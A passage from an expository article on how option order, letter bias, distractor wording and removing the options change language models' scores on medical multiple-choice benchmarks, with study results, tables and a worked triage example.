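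Suppose a model chooses "today" in version 1. Its answers to the other two versions depend on why it did so.

| How the model chooses | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the text | Today | Today | Today |
| By the letter C | Today | Rest | Rest |
| By third place | Today | Rest | Today |
| Torn between "today" and "ambulance", takes the earlier one | Today | Ambulance | Today |

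Version 2 can reveal that a model ignores the text of the options, but C is still the third option, so only version 3 can distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. The model that is undecided between answers never chooses "rest" or "two weeks". It still needs a slight preference to choose between the answers it is considering, so uncertainty works together with the other two causes.

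If a model changes its answer to one question when the options are reordered, the order may not be the cause, because many models answer with some randomness and may give different answers to identical text. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of medical tests, checked for this on a small, difficult set called M-ARC. Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart with shuffled options and 2 points apart with a fixed order, so most of its variation came from the order. For GPT-5.1, the difference was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without, so randomness could account for much of it.

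### The first experiments

The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on common sense, logic, algebra, chemistry and law. For each question, they looked for one order of the options that made the model answer wrongly and another that made it answer correctly. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on the common-sense questions in their original order, 71.7% with the worst orders and 94.6% with the best. On abstract algebra it scored 57%, 27% and 80%. An ordinary test would not produce the extreme scores, because it would not use the worst or best order for every question, but they show how many answers depended on the order.

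Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the models' sensitivity to option order to uncertainty between the top options combined with a preference for certain positions. When they kept only the two options that GPT-4 ranked highest, its accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed at 84.2%, as expected if it had mainly been choosing between those two. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models also said yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, though this is informative only if they said no for the other questions.

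In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 344 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, with the right answer always at D. They swapped the first two wrong options together with their letters, so that the list ran B, A, C, D and the right answer stayed in place. When GPT-3.5 answered wrongly, it chose the first option 41% of the time before the swap and 83% after it. The swap changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by 4.3 points and GPT-4's by 2.9.

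In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every right answer to the same letter and repeated the test for each letter. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a general collection of exam questions, was 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every one at D. GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 60.9% with the right answers at D to 74.2% with them at C.

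Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. Shuffling the letters hardly changed how unevenly GPT-3.5 treated them, but removing the letters and asking for the option's text made its answers far more even. The researchers concluded from this and similar results for other models that letter preference was the main cause of the unevenness, and that position preference was weaker and less regular. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the models' answers, so the second test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the letters.

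A newer paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), found instead that an option's position affected three models' choices more than its letter did. The models saw the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. Whether position or letter matters more probably depends on the model and the task, so testers would have to measure it each time.

### Correcting for a preferred letter

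Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which they call PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, the pull of the letter itself and the model's support for the text beside it:

P(letter) ∝ pull of the letter × support for the text

The correction estimates the pull and divides it out.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, say 5%. Ask each four-option question in four rotations, so that every text stands beside every letter once.
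2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its four probabilities. Every letter has now carried every text, so the texts contribute equally to all four averages, and any remaining difference is the letter's pull. Turn the averages back into probabilities that add up to one.
3. Average these pulls over the whole sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once. Divide each letter's probability by its pull, rescale the results to add up to one, and choose the largest.

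Suppose the sample shows a pull of 40% toward A and 20% toward each of B, C and D. On the calf question, the model gives 40% to A (rest), 10% to B (two weeks), 35% to C (today) and 15% to D (ambulance), so its uncorrected answer is A. Dividing each probability by the pull of its letter gives 1.0, 0.5, 1.75 and 0.75, which rescale to 25%, 12.5%, 44% and 19%. The corrected answer is C, an examination today.

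The method needs no answer key. It also doesn't need to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, because the letters stay in alphabetical order and the estimated bias includes both. When the method changed an answer, the model had usually been unsure, and the new answer had usually been among its top two choices. This is consistent with the idea that small biases decide the answer when the model is unsure.

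The correction assumes that the bias is about the same for every question, and it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them for GPT-3.5 by collecting 100 answers to each question.

### How much of this remains in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of moving every right answer to the same position, using newer models and five languages, in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst positions. The last column averages Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

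| Model | English, direct answer | English, step-by-step reasoning | Other languages, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Larger size and written reasoning both help in English, and Li and colleagues describe models with long built-in reasoning as almost immune. Large models do less well in other languages. GPT-5.2 averages 9.2 points, the same as the much smaller Qwen3 8B, mainly because of a 20.8-point gap in Chinese. A test in English could therefore miss a preference that affects patients who write in another language.

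### Three ways to measure stability

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the order of the options changes. To measure it, the tester converts each chosen letter back into the text it stood for and checks whether the model chose the same text every time. The flip rate depends on how many orders the tester compares. A model that guesses at random among four options flips on 75% of the questions with two orders and 98% with four. Flip rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

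The *recall spread* measures how unevenly a model treats the letters. The model's recall for A is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that it answers correctly, and the spread is the standard deviation of the four recalls. Recalls of 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% give a spread of about 7 points. If each question is asked with its options in only one order, the questions with correct answers at one letter may be harder than those at another, for instance because test writers tend to put "All of the above" last. Rotating the options so that each question's correct answer appears at every letter removes this problem.

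*All-orders accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every option order tested. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's worst-order scores are effectively the same measure. Testing more orders can lower this score but cannot raise it.

These measures can change a lot while ordinary accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two orders, with these results:

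- 70 questions right both times
- 10 right only in the first order
- 10 right only in the second order
- 10 wrong both times, 4 of them with a different wrong answer

Accuracy is 80% in both orders. The flip rate is 24%, because the model changed its answer on the 20 questions it got right in only one order and on the 4 where it gave two different wrong answers. All-orders accuracy is 70%.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling did not significantly change any model's accuracy, but the small models' results changed on 25 to 30% of the questions, compared with 0.5 to 6.2% for the leading models. The small models' gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

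### Stability and accuracy part ways

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked whether making a model's answers more stable also makes them more accurate. They tested four fairly small models on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions, and counted a flip whenever a model did not choose the same answer text in all rotations of the options.

One of their methods has two stages. The model first writes an answer without being shown the options. The same model then receives that answer along with the options and picks the option that matches it best. This order is meant to keep the options from influencing the written answer. The table compares this method with direct answers on MMLU.

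| Model | Accuracy: direct, two-stage | Flip rate: direct, two-stage | Recall spread: direct, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8%, 81.6% | 20.3%, 12.6% | 2.0, 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5%, 83.1% | 22.5%, 16.5% | 0.4, 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3%, 68.5% | 31.2%, 31.8% | 2.3, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1%, 59.4% | 54.7%, 49.4% | 5.6, 8.8 |

GPT-4.1 mini became much more stable but no more accurate. Qwen lost almost 6 points of accuracy and became no more stable. On the science questions, the method lowered accuracy for all four models and raised the flip rate for three. Some of the stability on MMLU comes from the set-up, because Hanna and Feng repeated only the matching stage for each rotation. GPT-4.1 mini still matched 12.6% of its answers to different options depending on the order, presumably because the written answer didn't clearly fit one option better than another.

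A model's answers can be completely stable and still often wrong. When a text-matching program handled the second stage, the flip rate was zero by design, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy dropped to 46.7%.

A low recall spread also doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. When answering directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest recall spread of the four models but flipped on more than a fifth of the questions. With written reasoning, Llama's recall spread fell from 5.6 to 0.8, so its errors no longer favoured particular positions, but its flip rate stayed at about 53%.

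All these models answered at the setting that should minimise randomness. Hosted models can still vary between runs, so some of the flips may be unrelated to order.

### A medical model and a suspicious result

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. They report that reordering the options changed the 4-billion-parameter version's answer 59.1% of the time on average, and that its accuracy fell from 47.6% to as low as 20.2%.

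The accuracy figures very probably result from a scoring error. A score of 20.2% is worse than guessing, and in another experiment in the same paper the model averaged 45.1% across four option orders on 1,000 MedMCQA questions, with little variation between orders. Scoring the answers against the old key after the options had moved would fit this pattern. A model that chose the same text every time would then appear to score about 17% after every option moved up or down the list, 25% after a random shuffle, and an unchanged 47.6% when only wrong options traded places. The reported figures are 20.2% and 21.9% for the two rotations, 27.3% for the shuffle and 47.6% for the swap.

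If the program also compared letters when it counted flips, the 59.1% figure is wrong too, because it includes questions on which the model correctly chose the same answer text under a new letter. One worked example in the paper counts a flip correctly, so the program may not have made this error. Until someone repeats the test, the figure should not serve as evidence of how unstable medical models are.

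Other results in the paper, which don't depend on reordering the options, are clear evidence that MedGemma is biased toward the letter A or the first position. A was the right answer to 32.2% of the questions, but MedGemma chose it 45.9% of the time. With three worked examples in the prompt, it chose A 76% of the time and its accuracy fell to 35.7%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave the four letters instead of from its written reply. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and the distribution of its choices across the letters was much closer to that of the correct answers. The earlier results for Llama 2 and Gemma 7B favored the written reply, so neither method is always better. For the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare 64.5% by probability with 38.2% by written answer. The second figure comes from a different test,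 with yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, so the 26-point difference is weak evidence about the scoring method.

### Voting over several orders

A simpler remedy than PriDe is to ask the same question with the options in several orders, match each chosen letter to its option text and take the most common answer. If each option appears in each position once, a preference for A helps them all equally and mostly cancels out. The method works without access to probabilities, but a four-option question takes four times as many requests. It also can't correct a model that favours the same distractor in every order.

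Voting over four orders raised MedGemma's accuracy on the 1,000 questions by about 4 points, from an average of 45.1% for a single order to 49.0%. The practical gain may be smaller, since the model scored 47.6% in the published order on the full set. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU test, voting added between 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 points for Llama, the least stable model. *PageRecall* reports a rise from 84% to 92%, but the test had only 50 questions, so this is a difference of four answers.

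Evidence from a clinical task is also modest. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a description of a seizure's signs and asked which of seven brain regions it had started in. They varied the order of the regions and added examples of similar cases, then compared this method with repeated answers in a fixed order. Six models scored higher with the new method, but a direct comparison of right and wrong answers confirmed the improvement for only one. The similar cases may have contributed much of the improvement.

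### Averages that hardly move

Several medical studies found that shuffling the options had almost no effect on accuracy. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over six medical question sets. Shuffling raised accuracy from 66.7% to 67.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 47.1% to 47.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used 100 MedQA questions, shuffling had no detectable effect on three of four models, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, gained 4 points.

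These results are compatible with a strong letter preference, because most tests already spread their right answers over the letters and shuffling replaces one fairly even arrangement with another. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when the right answer is A, 80% when it is B or C, and 65% when it is D. If the right answers are evenly spread, the model scores 80% both before and after shuffling. The preference shows only when all the right answers are moved to one letter, where the model scores 95% if that letter is A and 65% if it is D. Even on MedMCQA, where A is right more often than the other letters, this model would score only about 1.6 points more in the original order than with an even spread.

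A model can also score well on average while giving unstable answers. Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, shuffled the options of a 100-question exam five times because they had published the exam before and models might have seen it in training. All five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, averaged above 80%, and o1-preview beat the majority vote of a group of medical physicists. Yet each model's errors varied from one shuffle to the next, and on seven questions every model was wrong at least once. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the exam in a fixed order, so some of this variation may be random.

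*ABCD* (2026) reports that many models did best on a general test with ten options per question when the options were in their original order, and attributes this to reliance on position. Models that had memorised the published test would produce the same pattern.

Easy questions also hide instability, because when a model strongly favors one answer, a small preference for a letter or position won't change it. Hanna and Feng's models flipped far less on the science questions, where their accuracy was higher, than on MMLU. A flip rate measured on MedQA, where leading models score about 95%, may therefore be a poor guide to how often models flip on cases that are difficult even for a doctor.

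Accuracy also doesn't measure changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that read breast X-rays changed 40 to 99% of their answers after the options were reordered, mostly from one wrong answer to another. (The least stable model mostly switched to a newly added "none of these" or filler option, so the options themselves differed as well as their order.) In triage, such a change can matter a great deal. If a model chooses an ambulance for the man with the swollen calf in one order and a two-week wait in another, it has switched from over-triage to under-triage, but its accuracy on his case is zero both times. Researchers have since tested triage options in every possible order, an experiment covered in the later discussion of how format acts inside a model.

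## How the wrong options are written, and the clues they give

Guo and colleagues found that every added distractor lowers accuracy. The size of the drop depends on what the distractor says. An option that no informed reader would consider adds little competition, and a carelessly written one can even point to the right answer.

### A question that gives itself away

Suppose the man with the swollen calf has reached a doctor, and an exam asks what the doctor should do.

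> A. Order an X-ray of the knee and start a blood thinner
>
> B. Order an ultrasound scan of the leg veins, and start a blood thinner if it shows a clot
>
> C. Order an ultrasound scan of the leg veins and start antibiotics
>
> D. Always advise rest

A reader can find the answer, B, without reading the case. Two options mention ultrasound and two mention a blood thinner, but only B has both. This pattern arises when a writer starts from the right answer and changes one part of it at a time. B is also the longest option and the only one with a condition attached. D contains "always", a word that experienced exam-takers distrust because medicine has few rules without exceptions.

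Here is a repaired version.

> A. Order an X-ray of the knee
>
> B. Order an ultrasound scan of the leg veins
>
> C. Order tests on fluid from the knee joint
>
> D. Order a blood test for muscle damage

The options now have the same form and similar lengths. Each would be right for some patient with a painful leg, so a reader needs the case to choose between them. A suits someone who has fallen on the knee, C suits someone with a fever and a hot, swollen joint, and D suits someone with severe muscle pain after extreme exercise.

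Teachers have had written rules against such clues for decades. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check twelve general question sets against 19 of these rules, which require plausible distractors, a single right answer and no grammatical hints. They also searched for questions that a model can solve by spotting the odd one out, for instance when only one option is a drink.

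Some clues are hard for a question writer to see, such as how many Wikipedia passages resemble each option. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest to each question's combined options and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. Always picking the option with the most passages beat random guessing by 9.0 points on school science questions, but by only 2.4 points on 489 university questions about drugs and the immune system. The 2.4-point gain is about 12 questions, so this clue probably contributes little to medical scores. Zotos and colleagues did not test whether language models use it.

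### Ruling options out for bad reasons

Elimination is ordinary medical reasoning when the reasons are sound. For example, a doctor who sees a swollen calf also rules out a fracture and an infected joint. But a model can reach the correct answer by rejecting a distractor for a false reason, and the score will not show this.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, used the Spanish exam for specialist training to check whether models that answer correctly also have sound reasons for rejecting the wrong options. They took 108 questions on which physicians had published comments about the individual options, and had four open models give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared these reasons with the physicians' comments. Gemma 3 27B rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound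 reason in 13% of the questions it answered correctly. The share was 15% for MedGemma 27B, 19% for Qwen3 14B and 38% for Qwen3 8B. The models were about as confident in these answers as in the soundly reasoned ones.

One question describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become clubbed (rounded and swollen). MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but its reason for rejecting pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) was wrong. It said that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing, but fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician commented that the other diseases would not cause clubbing so suddenly. MedGemma's error did not make its answer wrong here, but it could lead to a missed diagnosis in a patient who does have fibrosis.

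The percentages are probably somewhat too high. No physician checked the judge, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that it marked good reasons as wrong when a model rejected a negatively worded statement. The models may also have reasoned differently when they gave only an answer, since asking for reasons lowered Gemma's accuracy on the same questions from 77% to 62%.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models treat the options they reject as wrong. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every option order, then asked it about each option separately in true-or-false form. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o accepted about 20% of the wrong options as correct and Llama 3 70B about 58%. Part of this may be a general tendency to answer yes. Still, these models had picked the right answer every time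 without consistently treating the others as wrong, and an exam that asks for the "most appropriate" treatment only requires them to rank the right option above the others.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the distractor a model had wrongly chosen with meaningless text and asked the question again. GPT-4o then correctly answered 48.6% of the MedMCQA questions it had missed, and Llama 3 8B answered 30.9%. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. So GPT-4o apparently had some relevant knowledge but had been misled by one distractor, while Llama 3 8B was probably guessing. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

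### Questions about a gland that does not exist

Scores on real exams reflect both medical knowledge and skill at reading questions and options. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by writing an exam on a subject nobody could have learned about beforehand, an invented organ called the Glianorex that supposedly releases hormones in response to emotions.

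A physician first wrote a short description of the gland's discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from its subsections. The models were instructed to write very complicated questions that needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 questions and Claude 224, and the same models translated them into French. Physicians checked samples at each stage. Two of them rated 100 of the English questions at about 6.9 out of 7, where 7 meant the level of the US licensing exam.

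Those two physicians, who had not read the textbooks, answered 27% of the 100 questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Fourteen language models, also without the textbooks, averaged 63.8%. GPT-4o scored 74% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and 72% on Claude's, and even Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 59% and 54%. The usual correction for guessing would lower the 63.8% average to 52%, which would imply that the models knew the answers to about half the questions, even though the gland in those questions does not exist.

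One of the published sample questions shows how a reader can choose well without knowing what the Glianorex does. The patient is a man in hospital with mood swings and tremors. He works night shifts, doesn't exercise, eats badly, drinks, and has a family history of "Emotional Intensity Disease". The right answer covers nearly every problem in this description, combining a laboratory test with a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a strategy for his body clock and stress management. Two of the distractors involve surgery and a "Neurexin transplantation".

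Griot and colleagues examined how a newer model, DeepSeek V3, reached its answers. It averaged 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the options, so much of its accuracy depended on the stem. It did not significantly favour longer or shorter options. In its written reasoning, it sometimes invented facts about the gland and sometimes applied knowledge of real autoimmune diseases. It also referred openly to exam technique, noting for example that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic".

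The experiment shows that it is possible to score high on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, but it doesn't measure how many points on a real medical exam come from test-taking skill.

Language models wrote every question, and may have left clues that other language models pick up easily. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, so it was not simply recognising its own style, but the two models may share the same writing habits. Professional examiners, by contrast, try out questions on students and discard the faulty ones.

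The skill involved is also partly medical, since we would want a doctor facing an unfamiliar illness to match the treatment to the patient's habits or reason from a related disease. Scores on the Glianorex test combine this reasoning with test-taking tricks, such as preferring the option that sounds most like an exam answer.

Two physicians are also a weak human baseline. They told Griot and colleagues that they had resorted to guessing because of the invented terms. Medical students with recent exam practice might have done much better if told to use every clue.

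Models that scored higher on the English Glianorex questions generally scored higher on MedQA too, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation between models. Griot and colleagues suggest that some progress on medical tests may therefore come from better pattern recognition. That is possible, but models with greater general ability would do better on both tests anyway. The comparison between Mistral 7B and Meerkat 7B, which its developers built by training Mistral on medical multiple-choice questions, is more telling. Meerkat beat Mistral by 7 and 3 points on the two English sets, and that training can't have taught it anything about the Glianorex. But it gained nothing in French, and differences this size on fewer than 300 questions could be chance.

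### Distractors from a map of medical knowledge

If weak distractors inflate scores, one remedy is to write stronger ones. Yang and colleagues, whose shuffling results appeared in the previous section, did this using PrimeKG, a knowledge graph (a database that links medical terms by their relationships). PrimeKG covers 17,080 diseases and about four million relationships between entities such as diseases, drugs, symptoms and body parts. Their method keeps the stem and the right answer and replaces the distractors in five steps.

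1. DeepSeek V3 lists the medical terms in the question and in its right answer.
2. A program finds each term in the graph. It looks for an exact match, then for a very similar term, and finally lets DeepSeek V3 choose among the ten closest.
3. Starting from each term in the question, the program moves to linked terms, skipping any that belong to the right answer. It keeps the few that most resemble the question and answer taken together.
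4. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, which produces chains of related terms that lead away from the right answer.
5. DeepSeek V3 receives the question, the right answer and the chains, and writes new distractors with a justification for each.

If the calf question asked for a diagnosis, the program might start from "calf swelling", skip "deep vein thrombosis" because it is the answer, and arrive at a burst cyst behind the knee. A burst cyst can look much like a clot, so it would be a far better distractor than a broken toe.

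On six sets of medical questions, DeepSeek V3's average accuracy fell from 67.0% with the original distractors to 56.9% with the new ones. The other five models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemini families, lost 10 to 12 points. Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 write distractors without the graph, which shows how much the graph contributed. The table gives DeepSeek V3's accuracy.

| Question set | Original distractors | Written by DeepSeek V3 alone | Written with the graph |
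|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | 70.2% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| MedQA | 85.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| *Lancet* cases | 72.7% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| MedMCQA | 76.9% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.7% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| *NEJM* cases | 75.6% | 61.4% | 59.3% |
| Average | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |

Most of the 10-point fall came from having a language model rewrite the distractors, and the graph added only about 2 points. On MedQA and MedBullets, the distractors written without the graph were harder than those written with it. On MedXpertQA, both kinds of new distractors made the questions easier, probably because experts had already written better ones. The MedXpertQA comparison may also be unfair, because the published prompt asks for exactly three distractors. If Yang and colleagues used it unchanged, these questions went from ten options to four.

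A more serious concern is that some of the new distractors may not be wrong. Yang and colleagues instruct DeepSeek V3 not to include any option that "could be interpreted as correct or partially correct", but they report no check by a clinician. Their method looks for terms close to the right answer and excludes only those it has matched to that answer, so a broader name for the same disease, or a second treatment that works equally well, could end up as a distractor. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), a similar project, uses a prompt that also rules out broader or narrower versions of the right answer. This is a sensible addition, but instructing a model to avoid such options doesn't guarantee that it will.

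If one rewritten question in ten had a distractor that was also an acceptable answer, and the model chose it over the listed answer half the time, accuracy would fall by 5 points, half the observed drop. Medical knowledge doesn't stop a model from losing points for choosing an acceptable answer, so the nearly equal drops for weak and strong models fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

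Earlier studies have found such faults. Only 68 of Bedi and colleagues' 100 altered MedQA questions passed a clinician's check. Balepur and colleagues found that the model-written distractors in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, lowered accuracy but also introduced implausible options and extra right answers. They used GPT-5 as the judge, and it agreed with human reviewers on 81% of verdicts about writing faults. A judge that never found a fault would have agreed on 74%, so the exact number of faulty questions is uncertain.

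### Polish exams without the usual help

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) kept the medical content the same but removed some of the help that the options give. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, including official English versions of some exams, and altered 68% of them. They removed the options from one group, discussed in the next section, and changed the other altered questions in three ways. The table shows how these changes affected Qwen3.5 122B, the best of their 21 models, on the English version of the final exam for doctors.

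| Change | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| List every true statement, instead of choosing a ready-made combination | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Choose every right option, with choices such as "A and B are correct" removed | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Right answer replaced with "none of the answers is correct" | 89.0% | 57.0% |

Over all the exams, the model's accuracy on these three groups fell by about 28 points in English and 31 in Polish.

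A question from the exam shows how much a list of combinations can help. It has three statements about the complications of chemotherapy, and the choices are "1 and 2", "all", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A model that identifies statement 3 as false can rule out three of the five choices. Both remaining choices include statement 2, so the model only has to determine whether statement 1 is true. In the altered version, it must classify all three statements correctly.

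The title of the paper asks whether high scores reflect true competence or bias, and the results suggest some of each. The original questions clearly reward elimination. But the altered questions are also harder for a reason unrelated to bias, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a three-statement question right 73% of the time and a five-statement question right 59% of the time. The third change also makes the task harder, for the reasons given in the section on missing answers. Doctors would presumably score lower on the altered questions too, but Lasik and colleagues did not test any.

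A bias can raise a model's score on the altered exam. On the Polish version of the doctors' exam, the accuracy of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% when "none of the answers is correct" replaced the right answer. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong preference for that option. That option was always correct in this group of questions, so a model that chose it every time would have scored 100%.

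Lasik and colleagues found little sign that memorization explained the high original scores. They tested whether six models could pick out the original wording of questions from 2015, 2020 and 2026 among altered copies. The models did about as well on the 2026 exam, which was too new for most of them to have seen, as on the older ones. In a web search for questions from a 2023 doctors' exam, 36 of 194 pages also contained the right answer, and a similar search for a specialist exam found none.

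They also report that a better instruction raised many models' scores, which they attribute to reduced bias. The older instruction contained a sample reply, "Correct answer is B", which may have made models more likely to choose B, but the largest changes must have another cause. Qwen3.5 9B scored 2.4% on the English exam for doctors with the old instruction and 78.5% with the new one. Guessing among five options would yield about 20%, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the model's earlier replies. None of the 21 models was a leading commercial one, and how far such models' scores would fall on the altered questions is unknown.

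### When a distractor hides an error or invents one

Weak distractors inflate a model's score when they leave out the mistake it would otherwise make. In the calf case, the dangerous mistake is to tell the man that he has pulled a muscle and should rest. If the distractors are an eye test, a course of antibiotics and a knee X-ray, even a model inclined to recommend rest will choose the examination, and the test won't detect that inclination. The list of options in a triage test therefore has to include a less urgent one that a hurried doctor might choose.

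Distractors that are too close to the right answer have the opposite effect. Enough of them will make a model that gives acceptable advice look less safe than it is. For example, a question might offer both "See a family doctor today" and "Go to an emergency department today", with the family doctor as the gold label. In some places a family doctor can arrange an ultrasound scan the same day, while in others only a hospital can. A model that chooses the hospital is marked wrong, although the man still gets his scan in time.

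Test writers can find such questions by having several clinicians take the test without seeing the answer key. If the clinicians split between two options, the writers can accept both or drop the question. Publishing which distractor the model chose would also help readers tell whether it missed a clot or recommended a hospital visit that many doctors would have recommended too.

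## The same questions with the options taken away

Better distractors make a multiple-choice test harder, but the right answer is still among the options. Several teams have removed the options, so the model has to answer in its own words. In most of these experiments, accuracy fell by 20 to 40 points, which suggests that exam scores greatly overstate models' medical knowledge. But one study, which used some of the same models and questions, found a drop of only a few points.

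### Recognising an answer and producing one

When the question about the man with the swollen calf lists four options, a model only has to pick an examination today over rest, a two-week wait or an ambulance. Without the options, it has to identify a possible blood clot and judge how urgent that is.

The options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants. The answer to "What should he do next?" could be "see a doctor today", "have an ultrasound scan" or "stop massaging the leg", and only the list shows that the question is about urgency. Without it, a model that recommends the scan may lose the point even though its answer doesn't show a lack of knowledge.

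A fair comparison therefore has to change the options and as little else as possible:

1. Drop the questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of these is *not* a cause of leg swelling?"
2. Keep the case word for word, and change the final question only where it refers to a list.
3. Let the model reason equally long in both forms.
4. Decide beforehand which free-text answers count as right, including synonyms, broader or narrower terms, and other acceptable treatments.
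5. Have clinicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially the rejections.
6. Give both forms to people as well, because they also do worse without options.

### Twelve models without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, with the options and then without them, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding. It fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets.

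The last column of the table shows each model's average number of tokens per question, counting both the prompt and the reply.

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points | Tokens per question: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,620, 490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 1,890, 900 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 1,680, 400 |
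| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 2,620, 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 1,890, 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 1,950, 1,270 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 1,820, 570 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 1,870, 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 1,690, 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,730, 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,620, 180 |
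| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,810, 210 |

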